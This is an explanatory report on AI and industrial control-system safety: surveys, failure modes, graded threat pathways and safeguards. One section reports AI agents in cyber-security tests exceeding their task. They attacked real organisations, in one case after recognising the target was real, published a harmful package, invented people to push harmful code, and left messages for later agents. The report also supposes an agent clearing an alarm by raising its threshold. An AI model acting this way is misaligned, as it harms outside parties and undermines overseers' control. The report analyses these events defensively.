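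Help Net Security does not give the number of respondents. The figure of 696 practitioners comes from a different SANS survey from the same year, which asked about running plants by hand. The event page for SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) lists a marketing director from OPSWAT, a security company, as co-presenter of the results. OPSWAT benefits if plant owners worry about AI, but that is no reason to think the figures are wrong.

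Other surveys give higher figures because they ask about a broader range of AI uses. Cisco, which sells network equipment, surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries and found 61% deploying industrial AI at scale, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026). That figure includes uses such as quality inspection, where the AI may only examine pictures of finished products.

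Few plant owners seem to have checked how their AI could affect physical processes. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a survey in which 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Two security companies sponsored the survey, which was mainly about AI for cyber security. But a security tool can also affect a physical process. If an AI agent disconnects the computer that runs the operator display because it looks suspicious, staff can no longer see what the plant is doing.

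### AI that already runs equipment

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, says that AI is moving from supporting roles into the control loop. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) says that early adopters are deploying AI controllers and that some companies are exploring AI agents for mining and for battery, solar and wind farms. He doesn't name any of these companies.

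Companies have published few detailed accounts of such systems. The best known is from 2018, when Google described an AI system that ran the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and sent the selected actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. The AI system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and operators could return to conventional automation at any time. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some energy savings.

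In 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa reported a harder test, in which its AI controlled distillation equipment at a working chemical plant for 35 days. The plant's owner later adopted the system for regular use.

Both accounts come from companies with a stake in the technology, and both describe systems trained for one process, not language models. They show that AI can run industrial equipment for long periods when engineers choose the process carefully and limit what the system can do. They can't be used to estimate how often such projects go wrong, because a company whose AI had ruined a batch of chemicals would be less likely to announce it.

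### Wrong numbers and outdated models

An AI system can choose a setpoint that looks sensible but is wrong. Suppose a water company lets one decide how full to keep a water tower. The company's records suggest that customers never need the top third on a winter night, so the system lowers the level to save electricity. This works until there is a large fire and the firefighters run short of water.

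The system made a reasonable choice from data that contained no large fire. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that rare, safety-related situations are difficult to capture in the data used to build such models. A limit check (discussed in a later section) would catch the mistake only if whoever set the minimum level had allowed for the fire brigade's needs.

An AI system could also learn unsafe practices from its training data. At Texas City, the liquid had risen above the range of the level sensor in 15 of the last 19 startups. A model trained on the refinery's records could have learned to treat this as normal.

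A language model can also make up a number. An engineer who asks for the pressure rating of a vessel might get the rating of a similar vessel, or a number that belongs to no vessel. The wrong answer would look the same as a correct one, so the engineer would still have to check the manufacturer's documents.

Even an accurate model can become less accurate over time, which engineers call drift. The agencies explain that drift happens when a model receives data unlike its training data, for example after a change in the production process. In the steam-heated vessel from the section on protection, mineral scale might build up on the heating surface over several months. An AI system trained during those months would learn to open the steam valve wide. If a maintenance crew then cleaned off the scale, the same valve opening would heat the liquid much faster than the model predicted.

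The temperature sensor would show the error, and a well-designed loop would correct it. But in the first hours after maintenance the plant is also starting up, when accidents are more common. If the sensor was faulty too, its reading might match the model while the vessel overheated.

The agencies recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. These thresholds only work if someone can tell that the model has become inaccurate, and slow drift may not produce any single reading that looks odd. The agencies therefore want staff to learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or what they see and hear.

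### Changes that come too fast or too late

A correct setpoint can cause harm if the system moves to it too quickly. Heating a thick steel vessel in minutes instead of hours stresses the metal because the inside expands before the outside warms up. A badly trained AI system could make such a change even with no intruder involved.

Delays in a control system can cause physical harm. Someone using a shower with a long pipe may keep turning up the heat because the water is still cold, then get scalded when the hot water arrives. A controller that acts on old readings overcorrects in the same way, and it may swing back and forth between too much and too little. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control, and that running them in the cloud can add delay. This could matter a great deal for a process that changes in seconds, though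 it matters little for a water tower that takes hours to fill.

Either error would usually cause a trip, which protects the people near the equipment. But the plant then has to start up again, and a startup is riskier than an ordinary day's running. If an AI system causes ten unnecessary trips a year, it also causes ten extra startups. A company that counted only injuries might not notice this added risk for years.

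### When staff stop checking

Owners often rely on an operator to catch the AI system's mistakes, which becomes harder when the system raises too many alarms. Suppose a pump develops a fault on 1 day in 1,000. An AI system checks it daily, catches nearly every fault, and raises a false alarm on 1 healthy day in 100. Over 1,000 days, staff would get about 11 alarms, of which 10 would be false. They could therefore learn to ignore the alarms, even though the system is right 99% of the time.

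For this reason, the agencies ask owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. They also point out that alarm errors distract operators and can lead them to make mistakes.

If a system has been almost always right for a year, an operator has little reason to spend twenty minutes checking its next recommendation, and may have forgotten how to work out the answer by hand. The agencies add that staff may misinterpret what an AI system tells them, and that many models give no usable explanation of how they reached a decision. Without an explanation, an operator may be able to check only the recommended number itself.

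Dependence on AI can also harm customers if the system disappears. Lee expects an "AI correction" at some point and asks what a plant would do if its AI supplier became unavailable overnight. No survey figure covers this directly, but SANS asked practitioners about losing their main automation supplier, with or without AI. Help Net Security reports that only 10% said they could keep operating indefinitely, and 58% expected to be down within a year. Most owners would therefore have some time to replace an ordinary supplier. They might have none if a cloud service was choosing the setpoints and suddenly stopped, unless the plant could fall back on its older automation.

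### Control programs written by AI

An AI system can affect a plant without being connected to it, because engineers can use one to write the program that a PLC runs. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect that equipment makers will build devices with AI features for engineering and modifying control.

The risk is a fault that stays hidden until conditions are unusual. Imagine that a language model writes a program for the household tank. It opens the supply valve when the water level is low, closes it when the tank is three-quarters full, and passes every test the engineer runs. A year later the level sensor's cable breaks and the reading drops to zero. The program treats the tank as empty and keeps the valve open until the attic floods.

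Human programmers make this mistake too, and experienced ones learn to look for it. An engineer who approves AI-written code may not have thought through each line as a human author would have. If the engineer also asks the same model to write the tests, the tests may leave out the case of a broken cable for the same reason the program did, which LOPA analysts would call a common cause.

The agencies advise owners to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment that is not in production, and only then in the plant. They say virtual controllers can speed up testing that doesn't need to model physical effects. Those effects are usually the main concern for a program that fills a tank or heats a vessel, so the slower tests are hard to avoid. Lee reports that boards and investors are pushing for adoption, which puts pressure on testing schedules. His company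 sells monitoring for industrial systems, but the Texas City supervisors who cut short the alarm tests were also under schedule pressure, and no AI was involved.

Testing is even harder if an AI system keeps changing the program while the plant is running, because the plant is no longer using the version that passed the tests. For these systems, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points where the system must wait for a person.

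The lack of reported accidents is somewhat reassuring, because organisations have used machine learning in industry for years and a large explosion would attract investigators. But Lee says that too many organisations cannot work out why something went wrong in their control systems, and that AI will make this harder. An investigator who finds a burst pipe and no record of the AI system's commands might reasonably conclude that the pipe was faulty.

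### Agents that attacked real organisations during tests

The second case concerns agents that exceed their task. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reports that two models were involved, but many copies were running as separate agents. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In METR's view, they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scorer worked.

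The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cyber security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations in six of those runs. In each run, Claude was asked to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. Anthropic had told it that everything was a simulation with no internet connection, but the test environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided them.

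The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, where 15 real computers downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to go further into that company's systems.
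- An internal research model broke into a company's online application, later worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on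 the same problem, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so none of them had to escape containment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another case, which Irregular had found, on the same day.

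The rate of such behaviour depended heavily on the test. AISI reports that the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, which would mean that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 runs. The figures are not comparable because AISI counted attempts, ran one difficult challenge repeatedly, and let later agents come across the work of earlier ones. A plant owner could not use either figure to estimate how often an agent doing office work would exceed its task.

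### Did any of them reach industrial equipment?

The agents in these accounts reached or tried to reach login details, databases, an online application, software projects and their maintainers. None of the accounts mentions a PLC, an operator display or a plant network.

Anthropic has not named the three organisations in its cases, and one of them might own a factory. It has also described only one of the 15 computers that ran the harmful package. Mythos 5 did not choose those computers, and didn't know the security company existed until the package ran there. One of the computers could in principle have been an engineer's laptop. But the package was meant to solve a puzzle, and nothing suggests that it could operate machinery.

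The agents also did not attempt anything that would have hurt someone if it had worked. To injure a person, an agent would have had to get into a plant's control systems and push a dangerous process past its safety protections. Stealing a password from a software company is at most an early step towards that.

The tests also differed from ordinary work in ways that made an attack more likely. The agents were solving cyber security challenges that required breaking into computers, and they broke into the wrong ones. They also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, which Anthropic believes would have blocked the behaviour. An agent asked to reconcile maintenance records is not told to break into computers and normally runs with those safeguards on.

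However, a plant could be easier to affect in one respect. The agents in the tests had to break into the organisations they attacked, but an agent at a badly organised company might already have a login that works on the plant network. It could then change a controller without doing anything a filter against hacking would recognise. The incidents provide little evidence about this possibility because the agents in them were breaking in, which is much more conspicuous.

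### What the incidents show about containment

Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test machines had no internet access, and neither had checked carefully enough to find out that they did. Plant owners may likewise be wrong to assume that the AI systems they buy can only read data, since many in the SANS survey could not say whether theirs could write to the controls.

Telling an agent about its limits did not replace enforcing them. Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access made matters worse, because Claude took it as a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Industrial engineers often test new control programs on a simulated copy of the plant that uses the same names for pumps and valves. An agent that had practised on such a copy could mistake the real plant for it, or an engineer could accidentally connect the agent to the real plant instead of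 the copy. No such case is publicly known, but Mythos 5 made a similar mistake after considering the right answer.

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models were pursuing their assigned task under a false assumption about where they were. This fairly describes much of what happened, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in that explanation. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model identified its target as real and continued anyway. AISI found that a faulty task description had led some agents to conclude that there was no permitted solution, but others went out of bounds even with instructions that would have worked.

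Accurate information about which systems are real would prevent much of the harm if false beliefs were the only cause. But if agents also look for forbidden routes when a task is difficult, a plant owner needs barriers that work whatever the agent believes. Suppose a maintenance agent is assigned to clear a pump alarm and can't find the fault. It could clear the alarm by raising the threshold, which would technically complete the task but disable a layer of protection.

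Detection was slow by the standards of an industrial accident. At Texas City, the crew had only minutes once the relief valves opened. Anthropic did not find its earliest incidents, which dated from April, until late July. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published had noticed nothing. AISI was much faster and contained its incident about an hour after an alert, but by then the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

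The damage was limited mostly by safeguards outside the agents' control. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the public site's own security system removed the harmful package after an hour, when 15 computers had already run it. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody's vigilance. A response after an hour would be too late if a vessel had released its contents, because nobody can take them back.

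Developers are starting to connect agents to equipment on purpose. Anthropic has announced a research preview of a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, which it is opening first to scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers. There is still little evidence of how agents behave with such equipment without supervision, since Booz Allen's models needed a person's approval before each physical action.

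## What separates a plausible pathway from a speculative one?

Warnings about AI and industrial controllers range from spoiled groceries to thousands of deaths. Many start from the same kind of fact, such as an intruder with an AI-written script or an AI agent with a login it shouldn't have, and differ in what the writer supposes will happen next. A claim turns speculative at the first step for which nobody has evidence. Six questions help to find that step:

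1. Does the AI system, or the person using it, have write access?
2. Is there a serious hazard at the site?
3. Can the controller bring the harm about at all?
4. Do independent protection layers remain?
5. Do people have time to step in?
6. Does AI change the outcome, compared with what people could do without it?

### How to answer the questions

A plant may use AI to summarise maintenance records or to run its pumps, and Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* points out that these uses have different consequences. A claim that an AI system is "connected to" a plant could mean either. If the system only gives advice, the claim has to include the person who acts on the advice and explain why they wouldn't notice it was bad.

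The hazard depends on the process and the people around it. When the danger comes from losing a service, it depends on how much customers need that service, so shutting down a heating plant may be harmless in June and dangerous in January.

Even at a dangerous site, a controller can do only what its equipment allows. A PLC that opens the water supply to a tank can flood a building, but it can't poison anyone if it has nothing poisonous to add. People often cite access to a controller at a dangerous plant as evidence that an attacker could cause harm, without saying whether that controller runs the dangerous equipment.

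An analyst can find out which independent layers remain by asking what would still work if the controller did the worst thing it could, and when anyone last tested it. Sometimes nothing would. In November 2026, freezers in several European countries accepted a setting of 50°C, which no freezer needs. ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* takes its title from this missing limit.

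People can step in only once they can find out about the problem, which may be long after the command arrives. In the 2026 SANS survey, organisations caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in the two previous years, according to Help Net Security. Detection after a day would be too late to save a freezer full of food and far too late for a tower of flammable liquid. But the survey measured how quickly organisations detected cyber incidents, and an operator may notice a rising temperature long before anyone finds the intruder.

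Judging how much risk AI adds requires a comparison. An intruder using AI should be compared with the same person using older tools or hired help. According to Help Net Security, SANS's report on AI threats found that attackers were mostly using the same entry points as the year before, but faster, on a larger scale and with less chance of detection. An AI system that the owner installed should be compared with the operator or automation it replaced. A system that trips the plant twice a year is an improvement if the old one did so four times.

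A firm "no" to any of the first three questions rules out the pathway from a wrong command to the harm, whatever the other answers are. A working protection layer, or enough time to act, makes the harm much less likely but still possible. If AI makes no difference, the harm can still happen, but restricting AI won't prevent it. "Nobody knows" is different from "no", which matters particularly for write access because many owners can't say whether their AI systems have it.

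These questions can be applied to a real case at a butcher's shop in Athens, where somebody remotely set the refrigeration to 150°C in November 2026. The intruder plainly had write access, and the hazard was spoiled meat. A refrigerator almost certainly can't reach 150°C, but it could let the meat get warm. The owner said staff couldn't override the setting by hand, and a technician needed two hours to regain control. Cold meat warms slowly, so the technician may have regained control before it spoiled.

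Reports of the attack's outcome conflict. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) says the meat was unaffected, while Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattacks on European refrigeration systems threaten food security*, citing a Greek newspaper, says the attack destroyed the stock. The number the intruder entered doesn't show whether the meat spoiled, but a thermometer reading from the meat would help settle the matter. Experts quoted by The Korea Times saw no evidence that AI was involved in these attacks.

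### Four claims, graded

In this table, a pathway is "plausible" if each main step has some evidence behind it, although nobody has publicly confirmed the whole sequence. It is "speculative" if at least one essential step has no evidence behind it.

| Claim | Grade | Closest evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost services or spoiled goods at poorly protected sites | Has happened, but with no confirmed role for AI | Attacks on refrigeration and small waterworks | Whether AI makes a difference |
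| Equipment damage or a trip caused by an installed AI | Plausible, and a trip is likelier than damage | AI systems that can already write to plant controls | Whether a bad change gets past the existing limits |
| Injury at one hazardous site | Plausible where protection is poor | Intruders who reached a safety system or disabled alarms | Whether the remaining layers fail while people are nearby |
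| Coordinated mass casualties | Speculative | A reusable attack toolkit, found before anyone used it | Whether protections fail at many sites at once |

#### Lost services and spoiled goods

The refrigeration attacks settled the first five questions for some sites. The intruders had write access, the goods were perishable, the controllers could warm them, many units had no independent limit, and the staff were asleep. Simple methods have also stopped a water supply. In *Securing Operational Technology*, Lee (2024) told Congress that an "unsophisticated" campaign against controllers in late 2023 had shut down a water scheme in North Mayo, Ireland.

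A service can even stop without anyone touching a controller. In May 2021, criminals attacked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Within about an hour, the company shut down its 5,500-mile pipeline because it feared the malware would spread to the control systems. The pipeline stayed shut for nearly a week, the journalist Kim Zetter testified at a 2025 congressional hearing (Zetter, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Fully Operational*). The question about write access is therefore a poor test for this kind of harm, since an owner's caution can cause the outage.

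What AI adds is uncertain. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, a former official at CISA, thinks that AI mainly lets attackers carry out ordinary attacks faster and in greater numbers. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Alspach (2026) reports McConnell's view that many attacks on industrial systems so far have needed no new methods. If he is right, AI would lead to more spoiled freezers and stopped pumps, with each incident much like earlier ones.

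The UK's National Cyber Security Centre strongly expects AI-powered malware to feature in ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe*. The forecast doesn't cover how many more services would stop. But AI will probably first make a visible difference through lost services, because so few other things have to go wrong for a service to stop.

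#### Damage or a trip caused by an installed AI

An installed AI may already have write access to the controllers, so nobody has to break in. A bad setpoint, or a good one applied too quickly, could then upset the process. Engineers understand each of these steps from ordinary automation, and none requires a new kind of failure.

A trip is more likely than damage because equipment usually trips when its protections work. To cause damage, the AI system's change would have to pass the controller's range checks, go unnoticed by the operator and stay within the shutdown limits. Slow wear could meet all these conditions. A system that saves energy by starting and stopping a pump more often might halve the pump's life without raising an alarm, and the maintenance crew would probably attribute the early failure to a faulty pump.

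No plant owner is known to have published how often its AI system causes trips, or how often the older automation did. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, and owners could fill it from records that many must already have.

AI agents are still rare in this setting. In the Takepoint Research survey described by Nozomi Networks, 5% of respondents regularly used one for industrial cyber security and another 16.2% were piloting one. Agents could therefore have caused few accidents so far, even if they turn out to be quite unsafe. The grade for this claim could quickly rise or fall as more owners install them.

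#### Injury at one hazardous site

Automatic control failures have killed people without any attack. In 2009, a metro train in Washington hit another that was stopped at a station, killing nine people and injuring 80. Zetter told Congress that the sensors had failed to detect the stopped train and the driver saw it too late. The hazard was serious, the automatic protection had failed, and there were only seconds to act. An intruder or a faulty AI system that created the same conditions could presumably cause the same result.

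At a well-run chemical plant, those conditions are hard to produce. In the layer calculation for the steam-heated vessel, the same wrong command was a thousand times more dangerous with only a relief valve left than with every layer working. A site's maintenance records are therefore a better guide to the risk from AI there than the model's test scores.

Intruders have already carried out separate parts of an attack that could cause physical harm. They got into a safety system in Saudi Arabia and disabled alarm logic in the United States. There is no confirmed case in which they also pushed a process into danger and hurt someone. The closest is the tram derailments in Łódź, where a teenager took control of the track points, though that may not count as an attack on a controller.

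Lee told the 2025 hearing that many people in cyber security were "sadly awaiting" the first direct deaths. He sees more industrial incidents than almost anyone, and his company sells protection against them. This expectation is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

AI could help a less skilled intruder reach the controller, or an installed AI system could make a dangerous mistake on its own. Either way, whether anyone got hurt would depend on the remaining layers of protection, most of which work the same way regardless of who or what sent the command.

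#### Coordinated mass casualties

Attackers can reach many sites at once, as they did with the French shops, and can prepare tools for many kinds of site. In 2022, Dragos and its partners analysed a toolkit called Pipedream, which they had found before anyone used it. Lee describes it as the first reusable toolkit able to cause physical disruption or destruction across different industries. His "best guess" in 2024 was that less than 5% of the world's infrastructure could detect such a toolkit and respond and recover correctly.

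Neither case involved many dangerous plants failing together. Suppose an intruder sends a harmful command to ten plants, each with the worst design in the layer calculation and therefore a 1 in 100 chance of an accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 1 in 10, of two or more about 1 in 230, and of three or more about 1 in 9,000. Each accident would also have to kill many people, which even a large one may not do. The Buncefield explosion engulfed more than 20 fuel tanks and killed nobody.

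These figures assume that the plants fail independently and that the intruder leaves the protection layers alone. If all ten plants shared a weakness that let the intruder disable their safety systems, several accidents could be far more likely. The laws of physics don't rule out this claim, but it is speculative because no one has shown publicly that many hazardous plants share such a weakness, or that an AI model could find and use one.

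A long loss of heat or power in freezing weather is a less speculative way for many people to die, because it doesn't require a vessel to burst or a relief valve to fail. But the outage would have to last for days, despite engineers trying to restore the supply and authorities moving people somewhere warm. The Ukrainian blackouts lasted hours. The heating outage in Lviv lasted almost two days, with no publicly known deaths.

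### How much does an attacker need to know about the plant?

Security specialists disagree about whether serious damage requires detailed knowledge of the particular plant. If it does, and that knowledge isn't written down anywhere a model could find it, a model that can explain control systems in general is much less useful to an attacker.

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, observed that people describe attacks on industrial systems as both easy and impossible. They used a laboratory testbed to work through two examples of what an attacker would have to gather and understand. They accepted that there was substantial evidence that the systems are vulnerable, but doubted that somebody with few resources and only public tools could manipulate a process in a chosen way while avoiding detection. They concluded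 that such attacks "might not be possible for every malicious actor".

Lee argues that differences between plants used to protect them, and that this protection is fading. In an essay on his website, he calls varied infrastructure "a sort of natural defense" against attacks that scale. He says that manufacturers are buying one another and settling on common technologies, partly because customers want them to. He told a press briefing in November 2026 that, until about 2021, a substation in Washington and one in Tokyo had different equipment and different ways of communicating, so attackers had to build each physically destructive attack from scratch. HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも* describes the briefing.

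The refrigeration attacks support his point about uniformity. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* explains that rival supermarket chains often buy from the same supplier, so one ageing product line can expose all of them. The attacks also needed little skill. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace says in Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again* that the intruders didn't use any previously unknown software flaw. They apparently needed to know nothing about the shops except that food spoils when it gets warm.

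Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides specify the harm. Green and colleagues were writing about precise, hidden manipulation. The supermarket intruders spoiled food without precision or concealment, because a single wrong setting directly caused the harm and there was often no other safeguard. At a plant with working protections, an equally crude command would probably trigger an automatic shutdown. Attackers need more knowledge to cause harm at better-protected plants, while at a poorly protected one, such as Texas City in 2005, an attacker with little knowledge might succeed by luck.

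Uniform equipment also helps an attacker more with getting in than with causing harm. Two plants may use identical PLCs for different processes, and a tool that can change values in both doesn't identify which values matter. But Lee also says that facility designs are becoming more alike, so an attacker who had learned how one plant behaved could reuse some of that knowledge at another. Nobody has yet seen Pipedream damage anything, so claims about its physical effects rest on expert judgement.

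Attackers' behaviour also supports Green and colleagues on the need for process knowledge. Dragos found that several groups had spent 2025 working out how commands travel through plants and where they take physical effect, and the SANS Institute describes one group's work as a shift to "genuine process comprehension". According to Help Net Security, some groups now specialise in getting access and hand it over to others who work on the industrial side. People with limited time would hardly do this if crude commands were enough. However, this behaviour also means that the best-resourced attackers are acquiring the knowledge they need.

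AI might weaken the protection that variety gives even if equipment stopped becoming more uniform. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that it used to make little sense to study a system of which only a dozen exist. He said studying one now might cost an attacker "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". This is a rough figure from someone with a commercial interest, and it covers only finding weaknesses in equipment. Understanding how a particular vessel responds when its steam valve opens is a different problem, and no public test has measured how much a model helps with it.

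On present evidence, an attacker needs little knowledge of a plant to spoil goods or interrupt a service at a poorly protected site. Published evidence falls far short of showing that an unskilled person with a chatbot could injure people at a well-protected plant.

### Three common errors

#### Treating access as harm

After the August 2026 US warning about AI-generated scripts, an executive at the security company Viakoo said that unauthorised access to PLCs could have severe physical consequences, such as "exploding pipes". SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* quotes him alongside the agencies' list of what "could" follow. A pipe explodes only if the process can build up enough pressure and nothing relieves it, and access to the PLC is not evidence of either condition.

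Experienced people make the same mistake. In 2024, Lee told Congress that the water supply in Oldsmar "would have been poisoned" if the intruder had succeeded. By then it was doubtful that there had been an intruder, and officials had said from the start that other checks would have caught the change.

The refrigeration attacks give a rough idea of how often access led to loss. The Swedish chain ICA said a suspected attack had affected equipment at 23 of its stores, and eight of them had to throw food away, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. About two-thirds of the affected stores therefore did not lose stock. In Denmark, suppliers stopped intrusion attempts that food producers had detected, Yeni Şafak reports.

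A temperature setting also doesn't establish that the food got that hot, as Outlook India's *From France To Sweden* notes of an ICA shop that found its cooling set to 50°C. Judging harm by the temperature alone can also understate it. A Belgian butcher's refrigerators reached only 18°C, but he lost about €15,000 worth of meat, according to Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe*.

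#### Treating a simulation as a plant

A test result applies only to what the testers built. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against PLCs of a kind that water utilities use. A waterworks also has pumps, tanks, staff, manual valves and hours of stored water, any of which may determine whether people are harmed, so the result does not by itself show that Claude can attack one.

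A researcher can use a cyber range such as AISI's Cooling Tower to answer the questions about write access and AI's contribution. The questions about hazards, independent layers of protection and time are harder to answer there because they depend on equipment and people that the range mostly lacks. For example, if the simulation omits a vessel's relief valve, the simulated vessel may burst even when the valve on the real one would prevent it.

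A real plant can also be less safe than a simulated one. A simulation's designer would not have thought to include the missing padlock or the unconnected emergency stop button at the Buncefield depot. A simulation with every safeguard working would have made the depot look very safe.

A model's failure in a simulation doesn't prove much, because a newer version may soon succeed. One version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower simulation, and a newer version finished it within two months.

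#### Treating the absence of deaths as proof of safety

No one is publicly known to have died from an attack on an industrial controller, but how reassuring that is depends on how many serious attempts there have been. If every determined attack on a hazardous plant had a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone, which would be alarmingly high, there would still be a 59% chance of no deaths after five attacks. The public record includes only a handful of attacks on hazardous plants, so it can't rule out a risk that high.

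The record is much better evidence about ordinary crime. Lee told the 2025 hearing that criminals attack thousands of industrial organisations a year, and that about a quarter of those attacks stop operations completely. If such attacks often killed people directly, somebody would very probably have noticed by now. But these criminals want a ransom, so we can learn little from their record about what would happen if an attacker wanted casualties. Zetter warned the same hearing that the scarcity of attacks on infrastructure "isn't because the systems are secure". She thinks some attackers could do much worse and have chosen not to.

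The number of deaths also leaves out near misses. In the SANS Institute's survey, the share of respondents who said an incident had affected safety rose from 8% to 13% in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The 13% could represent about 30 to 90 organisations, depending on whether SANS asked everyone or only those that had an incident. "Affected safety" might mean anything from a lost alarm to a narrow escape. The rise may partly reflect better reporting, but it doesn't support the idea that the risk is disappearing.

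Replacing industrial equipment takes years, so waiting for a death before acting leaves people at risk for years afterwards. Zetter described a flaw that a researcher discovered in 2012 in equipment used on American trains. The railway association dismissed it as theoretical because no one was known to have exploited it. In 2025, after the researcher and CISA threatened to publicise the flaw, the association announced that it would replace the equipment, in 2027 at the earliest.

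## Which safeguards reduce the risk most?

At a site that handles dangerous materials, the most valuable safeguards are those that still work when the controller does the wrong thing, such as an independent safety system or a relief valve. They protect people whether the harmful command came from an intruder, an AI system or an engineer's mistake. Many small waterworks and shops have little of this protection, and for them taking controllers off the public internet probably reduces risk the most for the least money. Nobody has measured how these safeguards compare, so this ranking is a judgement based on how past accidents and attacks happened.

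The table lists the measures in the order of the causal chain, from reaching a controller to the harm.

| Link in the chain | Measure that cuts it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider reaches the controller | Take controllers off the public internet | Routes through the office network, suppliers and USB drives |
| An intruder or AI agent crosses from the office to the plant | Separate the networks | Connections the plant needs for its work |
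| An AI system sends a command | Give it read-only data | Bad advice that a person follows |
| The controller accepts a wrong command | Check the value and how fast it changes | Wrong values within the limits |
| The process becomes dangerous | Keep the safety system independent | Poor maintenance and dangers its designers did not foresee |
| The process releases energy or material | Add protection that needs no software | Lost services |
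| Nobody notices in time | Monitor the process and the network | Fast processes and unanswered alarms |
| Customers lose a service | Rehearse isolation and manual operation | Long outages and too few trained staff |

### Keeping outsiders and agents away from controllers

In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as a way intruders first got in, up from 33% a year earlier. No other route grew as fast, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, thinks that because of AI-enabled scanning, owners can no longer assume that nobody will find the controller of a remote pumping station.

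Owners can often close this route without replacing the controller, but they first have to know the connection exists. A US government audit published in September 2026 found that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices, two years after the deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*.

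Engineers still need remote access to distant sites. In June 2026, NIST published *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector*, a guide to providing that access safely at water utilities. US agencies also recommend routing remote users through an intermediate computer and asking them for a second proof of identity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security*.

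Some intruders don't need a network connection. In the SANS survey, 24% of respondents named removable media, such as USB drives, as an entry point, up from 15%. Yet security for these devices fell from fourth to seventh among respondents' budget priorities.

Separating the plant network from the office network protects against both intruders and AI agents that exceed their task, though the quality of the separation varies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance issued jointly with American, British, Canadian and other agencies, counts two networks as physically separate only if they share no active equipment, such as switches or servers. Many companies instead use software settings to divide one physical network into several virtual ones. *CI Fortify* calls such controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a temporary step. It also says nobody should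 be able to control the plant's backup power from a less critical network.

Separation is especially important because many controllers execute any command sent over the plant network without checking who sent it. Manufacturers have offered more secure ways for controllers to communicate since the early 2000s. But operators told CISA that adding them to a component could cost as much as the original component, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026). Many preferred to spend the money on separation and monitoring, whose costs were more predictable.

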